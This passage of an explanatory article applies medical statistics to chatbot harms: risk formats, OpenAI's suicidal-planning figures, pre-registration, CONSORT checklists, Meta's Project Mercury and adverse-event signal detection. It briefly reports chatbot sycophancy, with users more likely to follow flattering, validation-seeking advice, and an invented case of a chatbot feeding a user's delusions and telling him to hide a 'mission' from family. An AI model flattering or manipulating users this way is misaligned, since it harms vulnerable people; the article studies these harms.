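Gigerenzer thinks the panic would have been much smaller if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase of 1 in 7,000. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), which he wrote with four others, recommends absolute risks over relative ones in general. Doctors need absolute risks too. In a survey of 150 gynaecologists that Gigerenzer describes, a third didn't understand what it means for breast cancer screening to reduce deaths by 25%. Most of that third thought screening would save 250 women in every 1,000, but the best estimate is about one in every 1,000.

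Later research supported the warning. According to The Pharma Letter's *Oral contraceptive clot link rears its head again*, researchers who pooled the studies put the increase at 1.7 times, and advised women and doctors to consider it when choosing a pill. The committee's comparison suited that choice, but a woman thinking of stopping the pill altogether needed to compare its risk with that of pregnancy. Pregnancy raises the risk of a clot to about 4 in 7,000, twice the risk on a third-generation pill, so a woman who stopped and became pregnant would have increased her risk.

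Even the improved version of the warning is incomplete. "1 in 7,000" has no time period, although the figures are probably annual, like those quoted in Parliament. It also doesn't show how many women the problem affected. A speaker in Hansard (1996), the record of parliamentary debates, said that about 1.5 million British women had been taking third-generation pills. Among them, an extra 1 in 7,000 would be about 210 clots a year. That is enough to justify a regulator acting, even though individual women had little reason to panic.

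The abortion figure depends on how many abortions there would have been without the scare, and nobody can be sure that reporting the absolute risk would have prevented the scare. The experiments show that relative figures influence what people say they would do more than absolute ones, but none of the comparisons in the Cochrane review measured what people did.

### How small risks feel

Readers also react differently to formats that are mathematically equal. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent equals 15 in 10,000, or about 1 in 667. In 16 of the 22 findings in Ancker, Benda and colleagues' *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), a risk seemed larger or more worrying as "1 in X" than in other formats. This could affect the NNH, because writers usually explain an NNH of 100 as one extra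 person harmed for every 100.

"1 in X" also makes comparisons harder. The difference between 15 in 10,000 and 7 in 10,000 is obvious, but few people could subtract 1 in 1,429 from 1 in 667 in their heads. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily when both risks are out of 100, 1,000 or another power of ten.

The choice between percentages and frequencies such as "15 in 10,000" is less clear. Ancker and colleagues found that people perceive a risk as equally likely in either format. But *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, which tested risks as small as 1 in 10,000, found that percentages made a risk seem lowest, followed by "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and "1 in x". The paper suggests giving both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side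 effects*, frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. Two of the risks in that experiment were 0.1% and 0.01%, close to OpenAI's figures, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, so even those who understood these two risks could not give the correct answer.

The evidence is better for test results. Cochrane found that people understood them better as "natural frequencies", which are counts that all come from one starting group, than as percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations. A chatbot company's classifier is also a test. A company could report that the invented classifier described earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%, but more readers would probably understand that it flags 740 of every million users and that 240 of those 740 actually show signs of psychosis.

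Some readers pay too much attention to the first number in a frequency and too little to the second, a mistake called *denominator neglect*. They would find 150 in 100,000 more worrying than 15 in 10,000, although the two rates are equal. Ancker and colleagues found mixed evidence for this bias, though psychologists often present it as well established. Two classic experiments showed it, but most later comparisons of different denominators found no difference in how likely the event seemed.

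Replacing the numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. On drug labels, "common" means a 1% to 10% chance of a side effect, but people who read the word think the side effect is more likely than people who read the numbers do. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong. If OpenAI had used the drug-label scale and called suicidal planning "uncommon" among its users, readers might have imagined a rate well above 0.15%. It is hard to predict whether readers will guess too high or too low from words that have no official definition, such as OpenAI's "extremely rare".

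### 0.15%, or more than a million people

OpenAI published only the percentage, 0.15%, while ABC7's headline gave only the count, over a million people a week. Platformer gave both and wrote that such figures may look low as percentages but are "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient information, recommends stating the number, the time interval and the group it refers to. OpenAI's percentage follows this standard advice, but readers who see only the percentage may not realize that it represents more people than live in many cities. The headline gives the number and the week but not the 800 million users, so readers can't tell whether suicidal planning affects one user in ten or one in a thousand.

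Neither version has a comparison group. Platformer adds that 12.6% of Americans aged 18–25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which makes 0.15% look tiny. But the 12.6% figure covers a year, includes thoughts as well as plans, and describes young Americans, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers one week and users of all ages worldwide. Both versions also look more certain than they should. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially", but a headline has little room for that warning.

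One sentence can include the rate, the count, the period, the comparison and the uncertainty:

> As of October 2025, about 15 in every 10,000 people who used ChatGPT in a given week (0.15%, or about 1.2 million people) had conversations that OpenAI's software flagged for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has not published the software's error rates, and nobody knows how many of these people would have shown such signs without ChatGPT.

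The sentence is long because the comparison and the margin of error are missing, and it takes more words to explain that than to give two numbers. Suppose a company ran the trial of 3.3 million people described earlier for a year, and found a serious harm in 11 per 10,000 chatbot users and 10 per 10,000 others. It could then write:

> Over one year, 11 in 10,000 people who used the chatbot came to serious harm, compared with 10 in 10,000 similar people who did not use it. Among 100 million users, that difference would mean about 10,000 extra cases (95% confidence interval 3,000 to 17,000).

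This version doesn't need an NNH, because readers can already see the one extra case in 10,000. Small changes in wording could still affect how they react. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read "10, plus 1 more" than when they read "10" and "11". They found no studies on how to present the uncertainty of a difference. For single risks, Ancker and colleagues found that showing a range sometimes makes people more worried and sometimes has no effect.

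### Can a large company hide behind a small percentage?

A critic could object that absolute risks favor the largest companies, because a tiny risk can still mean thousands of cases among a billion users. A company could truthfully call a harm "very rare" for years while the number of people affected grew with its user base.

The usual reply is that a company should always publish the rate and the count together. This is a good rule, partly because a count alone can hide a high rate in a small product. If 2% of a companion app's 100,000 weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 2,000 people, compared with OpenAI's 1.2 million, but the app's rate would be 13 times higher.

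Research on graphics suggests that the pairing could also change how readers react. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that differences look larger when a chart shows only the people affected than when it also shows everyone else. A bare "1.2 million people" resembles the first kind of chart, so adding the 800 million might alarm readers less, and adding the 1.2 million to a bare 0.15% might alarm them more. A company can't force journalists to quote both numbers, but if it publishes only the rate, it leaves reporters to work out the count themselves, as they did with OpenAI's, and has less control over how they describe it.

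None of these reviews includes an experiment on harms from AI. They all cover health information, and even the 2025 reviews searched only for studies published up to 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by randomly assigning a few thousand people to see "0.15%", "1.2 million people" or both, then asking them how common the problem is and whether ChatGPT causes it. The second question may matter more, because people could understand both numbers and still assume that ChatGPT had made 1.2 million people suicidal.

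## Pre-registration and reporting checklists

A risk difference can mislead even readers who understand it if the company measured 20 harms and published only the one that looked best. Pre-registration is medicine's main defence against this. Before they see the data, researchers publish a dated list of the outcomes they will measure and their analysis plan, usually in a public registry such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Anyone can later check whether they dropped an outcome, swapped it for another or never published the study.

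### Twenty outcomes, one false finding

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on its users, and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers report only that result, readers will think it came from a single test with a 5% error rate. Real outcomes are often correlated (for example, people who sleep badly also tend to be anxious), so the true figure is usually below 64% but well above 5%.

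A company that studies its own product has the opposite temptation. Suppose its chatbot causes harm, and a trial measures that harm in five independent ways, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. There is a 67% chance that at least one measure will fail to detect the harm, and the company could publish only that one.

The standard correction for testing 20 outcomes divides the usual 5% significance threshold by 20, so each result must pass a threshold of 0.25%. This brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%, but it also makes real harms easier to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a harm at the usual threshold has only about a 41% chance at the stricter one, and restoring the 80% would take nearly twice as many participants. A company could therefore hide an important harm by adding 19 trivial outcomes to the list. Researchers usually avoid this problem by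 registering one primary outcome, which they test at the full 5%, and treating the others as secondary.

### How well registration works in medicine

Study 329, an antidepressant trial, shows what can happen without a public plan. It compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older drug in 275 depressed adolescents, and the 2001 paper on the trial presented paroxetine as effective. In *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) used company documents from a lawsuit to reconstruct the original plan. The plan listed eight outcomes, and paroxetine had not beaten the placebo on any of them. The company's researchers had tested at least 19 other outcomes, and four of the 27 outcomes favoured the drug.

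The 2001 paper also made the harms hard to see by listing suicidal thoughts or gestures in five patients on paroxetine as "emotional lability". When Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the patient records in 2015, they counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour. Registering the outcome would have prevented this only if the registration included a case definition.

Whole studies can also go unpublished. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) tracked 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had told the FDA about. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. The researchers could identify the missing trials only because the FDA had a complete list, and nobody outside the AI companies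 has a list of their experiments on users.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have published new trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling patients, but published trials still often depart from their registered plans. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five top journals with their registrations or protocols. Of these, 58 had discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the journal. On average, researchers had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added about five undeclared outcomes per trial. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

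American law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of finishing. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that 41% of 4,209 such trials had results posted by the deadline, and 64% had results posted at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at that time the government had never imposed one. A registry for AI experiments would need someone to check compliance and a penalty for researchers who ignore it.

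### What the checklists ask about harm

Researchers commit to what they will measure in a registration, then use a reporting checklist to see what they should tell readers afterwards. The 2001 version of CONSORT, the main checklist for trials, had one item on harms, according to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*. Its developers published a separate harms extension in 2004, and CONSORT Harms 2022 adds the harms items to the main checklist.

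It asks researchers to define their outcomes in advance for both harms and benefits, including how and when they will assess them. They should explain any later changes, say why they left an outcome out of the paper, and report zero events if they found none. They should also describe how they identified harms they had not planned to measure, and which of these they chose to report. This last item is important because a paper that lists only side effects affecting at least 5% of patients omits rarer harms.

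Few trials do all this. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* scores eight trials of therapy with the drug MDMA against the checklist. The median trial satisfied half of the applicable items, and only three trials fully defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms. In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, which covers cosmetic nose surgery, only 14 of 58 trials did so. The MDMA papers date from 2011 to 2023, and most could not have followed a checklist from 2022, so these scores are better evidence that medicine needed the checklist than that it works.

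The general checklist has since improved somewhat. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes items for the registry, registration number and date, and for how the researchers defined and looked for harms.

Two other guidelines deal with AI specifically. CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published in 2020, adds 14 items for trials of medical AI. Researchers must state which version of the system they used, which is essential for chatbots. They must also report any analysis of the system's errors or justify not doing one. An analysis of errors doesn't measure injuries, because a doctor may spot a fracture that an X-ray program missed, and a patient may be hurt by following an answer that contained no error. CONSORT-AI relies on the general CONSORT checklist for reporting what happened to the patients.

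CHART, from 2025, is a checklist for reporting studies in which researchers put health questions to a chatbot and grade its answers. Its items include the model version and the prompts. These studies judge harm from the answers, so researchers could follow CHART completely without involving any users. For a trial of whether a companion app makes people lonely, CONSORT Harms would be more useful, together with the CONSORT-AI item on reporting the AI system's version number.

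### An AI trial with several possible outcomes

The AI Security Institute's trial of advice from GPT-4o shows which choices a registration would need to fix. Luettgau and colleagues name self-reported advice-following as a primary outcome, yet half of their paper's title is about well-being. They measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires into one score, and combining them differently could have given a somewhat different result. For individual harm, they used two questionnaires and two definitions of getting worse, which makes four outcomes. Comparing each of the eight advice groups with the hobby group on all four gives 32 possible comparisons. If the researchers had tested each separately at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 81%.

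The researchers instead fitted statistical models to all the groups together and found no clear differences, so the main concern is a missed harm rather than a false alarm. Because of its size, the trial could have missed an extra three harmed people in every hundred. The researchers based the number of participants on similar studies and did not formally calculate how many they needed. A registration could have required them to decide first how much extra deterioration would worry them.

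The paper is better at separating planned analyses from unplanned ones. The main analysis found no link between how sycophantic the chatbot was and whether people followed its advice. When the researchers split sycophancy into its components, they found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery or more validation-seeking. They label this analysis "post-hoc exploratory", so readers know to treat the finding as an idea to test in the next trial.

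### Project Mercury

The best-documented recent dispute about an unpublished harm study concerns Facebook. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Facebook's owner, describe the study in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which quotes internal company documents. In late 2019, Meta's researchers planned a study, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine questionnaires with data from the apps and from participants' phones. The design was much better than outside research, according to an internal document.

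In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had biased the answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco firms that kept quiet about cigarettes.

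Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the study stopped because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In a reply quoted by Legal Reader, Stone said the researchers had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects", and that it ended after a pilot showed they could not. Firstpost reports his argument that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better after they stopped using it. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting its documents selectively.

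Stone's scientific point is reasonable, because nobody can give up Facebook without noticing. The study that paid people to stop using ChatGPT has the same weakness. But researchers can publish a result and explain the weakness, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) did with another deactivation experiment they ran with Meta in 2020. People who gave up Facebook for the six weeks before the US election scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a measure of emotional state than people who gave it up for only the first week, which is a small effect. The plaintiffs' passage on Mercury gives no effect size, sample size or confidence interval, so the result Meta is accused of burying may have been just as small.

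The 2020 experiment also shows how registration limits what researchers can claim. Its researchers estimated that giving up Facebook made people less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the result fell just short of the significance threshold they had registered. Nieman Lab quotes them reporting this, although Gentzkow added that the effect was "not tiny". Without a registered threshold, they could have chosen a looser one and reported the effect as significant.

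The main question about Mercury is when Meta decided what would count as a failed pilot. If the researchers wrote in 2019 that they would stop unless they could rule out expectation effects, they stopped according to plan. The plaintiffs have a much stronger case if someone thought of this reason after seeing the results. A dated public registration would have settled whether the stopping rule came before the results.

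The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the Senate in December 2020, when it answered "No" to a question about whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety. The pilot supports this accusation less strongly, because the quoted result is about people who stopped using Facebook and doesn't single out teenage girls.

Another example in the same filing shows why a registration should specify the denominator. Meta publicly estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. In an internal survey of nearly 250,000 users in 2021, 6.7% said they had come across self-harm or suicide on its platform within a week. Both figures could be accurate, though the plaintiffs call the public one misleading. If 0.05% of the posts that people see break the rules, someone who sees 140 posts a week has about a 7% chance of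 seeing at least one that does. The survey may also have counted posts that the rules allow. A company that has both figures can publish the smaller one unless it has already committed to reporting the other.

Insiders have also accused AI companies of holding back research. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible damage to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the scope of that research. Outsiders can't easily judge this dispute because they don't know which studies the team had started.

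### A registration for a model update

Some AI researchers have proposed borrowing the practice. In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer recommend it for studies of language technology and suggest questions that researchers should answer before they begin. Those suggestions are for academics. A chatbot company that wanted to test whether an update harms users might register something like this, with invented numbers:

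| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 1.1 million adult weekly users who agree to take part, half of them randomly assigned to each version |
| Versions | The current model and the update, both identified by date and left unchanged for 28 days |
| Primary harm | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on at least two of the 28 days |
| Measurement | One classifier, fixed in advance, that reads only the users' messages. Clinicians who don't know the version check samples of flagged and unflagged users from both groups |
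| Smallest difference of concern | 3 extra users per 10,000, on top of an expected 30 |
| Main analysis | Absolute risk difference with a 95% confidence interval, counting everyone in their assigned group |
| Secondary outcomes | Signs of psychosis or mania, emotional attachment, and a survey of 20,000 users in each group |
| Stopping rule | An outside panel looks at the data on days 7, 14 and 21, and stops the test if the update looks worse with a p-value below 0.001 |
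| Publication date | 90 days after the test ends, whatever the result, even if it ends early |

The size of the test depends on the smallest difference of concern. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 30 to 33 per 10,000 takes about 550,000 people in each group. The company could call the update "no worse" only if the whole confidence interval for the difference were below 3 extra users per 10,000. If both groups had the same risk, the interval would extend about 2 per 10,000 in either direction, and the update would pass. With only 10,000 people per group, it would extend about 15 in either direction, so the company couldn't pass the update by running a test too small to detect the increase.

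The threshold for stopping early is strict because repeated checks produce false alarms. If the panel looked at four equally spaced points and stopped the first time the p-value fell below 0.05, it would find a difference that didn't exist about 13% of the time. The company could still withdraw the update at any time, but it would have to publish the date, the data it had seen and its reason, a record that is missing for Project Mercury.

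Registration can't fix one weakness in the design. If the update makes the chatbot warmer, users may become more willing to tell it about suicidal plans they already had. The flagged share would then rise even if nobody was worse off. The survey could help because it would ask both groups the same questions outside the chat.

### Objections from the companies

AI companies change their models much faster than researchers usually write protocols. The AI Security Institute ran its trial in July 2025 on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model the following month. A company could register one standing protocol for all its updates, specifying the harms, classifier and analysis, and then add a page with the dates and versions for each test. Britain's RECOVERY trial similarly used one protocol to test a changing list of COVID-19 treatments. About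 three months after enrolling the first patient, its researchers announced that dexamethasone saved lives. Observing users for 28 days would still delay a company that releases updates every few weeks, so it might reserve these tests for major updates.

A second objection is that researchers can't register a harm they haven't thought of. Few people planning a chatbot trial in 2022 would have listed delusions as an outcome. Researchers can still look for unexpected harms after registering a trial if they label what they find as exploratory, which Luettgau and colleagues did with flattery. Under a standing protocol, a worrying exploratory result from one update could become the primary outcome for the next. A result that arose by chance would have only about a 2.5% probability of reappearing in the same direction. When a harm is too serious to wait for a second test, the company should act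 on the exploratory result and say that the evidence is uncertain.

Companies may also regard their experiments as trade secrets, since competitors could learn about a new model from a registration weeks before its release. Companies could instead file sealed registrations, which a registry dates immediately but publishes later. The Open Science Framework, a research registry, lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, though a few months would be enough for a chatbot update. But a company could file ten sealed plans and open only the one whose experiment had a good result, so the registry would have to show how many plans each company had filed and open all of them on schedule.

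The hardest objection is that published findings can be used against the company that releases them. In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The analyst had seen this happen after a famous leak. A full report with a registered plan would be harder to misrepresent than a few leaked slides, so this is partly an argument for registration. But even an accurate report of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that expects this may decide not to run the study. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes unredacted documents in which Meta rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health.

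Voluntary registration would put the most careful companies at a disadvantage, because a company that never tests for harm has nothing to register or publish. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring a registered test for every major update to a chatbot with more than, say, 100 million users.

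## Adverse-event reports: from single cases to detected patterns

Medicine relies on reports of individual cases to find the rare harms that even registered trials miss. A single report is weak evidence, so drug safety specialists have developed ways to judge each case and to search large collections of reports for patterns.

### One report about a migraine pill

Suppose the migraine pill from the invented trial is now on sale. Three weeks after starting it, a 41-year-old woman develops jaundice and goes to hospital with liver damage. She, a relative or her doctor can report this to the regulator or the manufacturer.

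A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The patient's age or initials count as identification. Regulators require so little because few doctors would report anything if they first had to prove that the drug caused the reaction.

The regulator then checks whether the case is "serious". A case is serious if the patient died, nearly died, was admitted to hospital or kept there longer, or was left with a lasting disability. It also counts if a baby had a birth defect or doctors judge the event medically important for another reason. Seriousness depends on the consequences of the event, not its intensity, so a severe headache treated at home usually isn't serious, but one that requires a night in hospital is. A chatbot user admitted to hospital with psychosis would meet this definition, but someone who gives away their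 savings on a chatbot's advice probably wouldn't.

Next, an assessor judges whether the drug caused the event. The World Health Organization's WHO-UMC system uses verbal categories. A reaction is "possible" if its timing fits the drug's use but a disease or another drug could also explain it. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping the drug. "Certain" usually also requires the reaction to return when the patient restarts the drug.

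The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses points instead. The table applies it to the woman and to an invented chatbot user. He spends weeks discussing a secret mission with a chatbot, enters hospital with delusions and recovers within a month. An answer of "not known" always scores zero.

| Question | Points for yes / no | Woman on the pill | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 / 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
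| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes: +2 | Yes: +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | Yes: +1 |
| Did the reaction return after restarting? | +2 / −1 | Not tried: 0 | Not tried: 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | No: +2 | Not known: 0 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Not tried: 0 | Not tried: 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 / 0 | No: 0 | Doesn't apply: 0 |
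| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Not known: 0 | Yes: +1 |
| Has the patient reacted to something similar before? | +1 / 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | Yes: +1 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Both cases are "probable", but the man's score is much less convincing. The woman's doctors tested her for viral hepatitis and asked about alcohol. Nobody has checked whether the man was using cannabis or had a family history of psychosis, and the scale doesn't subtract points for these missing checks. If cannabis alone could explain his delusions, his score would fall to 4, or "possible".

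His other points are also doubtful. He stopped using the chatbot when he entered hospital, where he also slept properly and took antipsychotic drugs, so any of the three could explain his recovery. He became more deluded as he spent more hours with the chatbot, but the extra hours may have been a symptom. If he went back to it and relapsed, the relapse might have begun before he went back, and the company might have replaced the model in the meantime. After a suicide, nobody can observe whether stopping the chatbot helps or restarting it causes a relapse.

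Chatbot cases do have one big advantage, because a chat log records the time and content of every message, while the woman's doctor has to trust her memory of when she took each pill. An investigator could see whether the man or the chatbot first mentioned the mission, and whether the chatbot told him to hide it from his family. If the company had kept the old model, the investigator could also replay the conversation many times to see how often the model gave the same replies. This would show how the model tends to reply, but not whether the man would have stayed well with a different model.

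Published cases often include chat logs but not the person's medical history. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a recorded evidence type, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one relied mainly on medical or police documents. Four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation. For most cases, an assessor using these articles would have to answer "not known" to the question about other causes.

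### Searching thousands of reports

One case of liver damage could be a coincidence, so regulators also look for a drug with an unusual mix of reports. Suppose their database contains 600 reports about the migraine pill and 800,000 about other drugs:

| | Liver damage | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine pill | a = 12 | b = 588 |
| All other drugs | c = 4,000 | d = 796,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* is (a/b)/(c/d). Here it is (12/588)/(4,000/796,000), or about 4.1, so the odds that a report concerns liver damage are about four times as high for the pill as for other drugs. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 7.2. Under a common rule, a combination is a possible safety signal if there are at least three reports and the whole interval is above 1. Specialists then read the 12 reports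 and decide whether to investigate further.

The ratio is neither a risk nor a relative risk, because its formula doesn't include the number of people who took the pill. It would be 4.1 whether there were 60,000 users or six million.

Some kinds of underreporting don't change the ratio. If doctors report only half as many of the pill's side effects, liver damage and everything else alike, a and b both halve and the ratio stays the same. The count of 12 is much harder to interpret. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, 12 reports would represent 200 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, which would put the number of cases anywhere from 67 to 600.

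Publicity can distort the ratio as well as the count. If a newspaper story about the pill and liver damage prompts doctors to report 24 older cases, the ratio jumps from 4.1 to 12.2, although the pill is no more dangerous than before. If a patients' website instead leads 1,800 people to report nausea, the ratio falls to exactly 1, and the signal disappears.

Publicity is a bigger problem for chatbots because most public cases come from the news. Chung and colleagues searched for articles from November 2022 onward, but all 71 they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Google News may have favored recent stories, but lawsuits also affected the coverage. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and families are more likely to sue over a death than over lost sleep.

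Among the articles with a recorded severity, 8 of 10 about Character.AI described a suicide, compared with 27 of 49 about ChatGPT. The reporting odds ratio is (8/2)/(27/22), or 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 17. This isn't a signal, because the interval includes 1, and the interval should be wider still because several articles can describe the same death. All ten Character.AI articles were also about minors, and 19 of the 21 articles about minors involved a death, whatever the product, so the ratio may only reflect which stories about teenagers newspapers print.

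### Asking every participant

Trials can avoid these problems by asking everyone in both groups the same questions. One trial in the review *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* tested an online therapy program for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Fifteen people in the program group (32%) had mild adverse events, mostly anxiety and low well-being early in treatment, compared with six people (13%) who received supportive therapy. The risk difference is 19 percentage points, and the NNH is about 5 (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 36). By three months, all but four people had recovered. Reports sent in by patients could have revealed the anxiety, but they would not have shown that 13% of the comparison group had similar problems.

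Several other trials in that review recorded no adverse events in either group. This is hard to believe if researchers asked about them, because in any sizeable group of people with mental health problems, someone will usually feel worse for a few weeks.

In the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, staff monitored harm by reading the conversations. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the others were on a waiting list, and both groups filled in symptom questionnaires. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including medical advice.

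This kind of supervision can catch problems that participants would never report. However, the 15 interventions can't be compared with the waiting list, because people on it had no conversations for staff to read. The 13 bad replies are closer to near misses than to adverse events, since a person who quickly received a correction may not have been harmed. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, who may be the most vulnerable to a bad reply.

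Olisaeloka and colleagues found 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots. Only two formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was. One of the two was the Therabot trial. The other, a study of a chatbot called Woebot, recorded four instances of undesired behavior, including a message that endorsed being hungover.

Reviews of older digital treatments found similar gaps. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined trials from a public registry. According to *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, 69% of the 23 trials had published something about how they would identify adverse events, but only 26% gave the number of events in their main findings, and 17% examined whether the treatment had caused them. *Patient Engagement with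 Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* found that 12 of 14 trials didn't report on harms at all. A review of therapy chatbots, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found no serious adverse events that researchers had directly attributed to a chatbot, but this is only slightly reassuring because many of its studies gave no information about adverse events.

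Even a small study can report how many participants had safety alerts and what happened next. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a 2026 pilot with no comparison group, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required them to contact the participant.

### Testing reports as they arrive

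A product may be safe for most people but dangerous for a few, as antidepressants may be for some young adults. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that looks for such groups while reports are still coming in. The test needs the stream of reports, a list of groups (such as men aged 18–29), each group's share of everyone exposed, and a factor, β, for how much overrepresentation would be worrying. If young men are 10% of the people exposed and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that they account for more than 20% of the reports.

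Repeating an ordinary significance test after every report would produce too many false alarms. The researchers' most successful alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets each time that the next report will come from a young man. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 80% if it does and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't. If young men file exactly 20% of reports, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and one gambler for each, flagging a group only when its gambler reaches $290 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%.

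If half the reports came from young men, the gambler would reach $290 after about 31 reports. The real test also adjusts the bet sizes as evidence accumulates.

Dai and colleagues tried this on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, an American database of voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share from vaccination statistics. With β set to 2, the test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

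The test benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers chose myocarditis knowing it had turned out to be a problem, though they suggest that early case studies could have led a real regulator to look at it. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so the test can show that reports are concentrated among them but not that the vaccine is the reason.

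The result also depends on how readily the group reports harms. If a group reports its harms at most b times as readily as the average person, a flag means that its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, this lower bound is 1.4 times the average. If b is 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the group may not have a raised risk at all. Nobody can calculate b from the reports alone.

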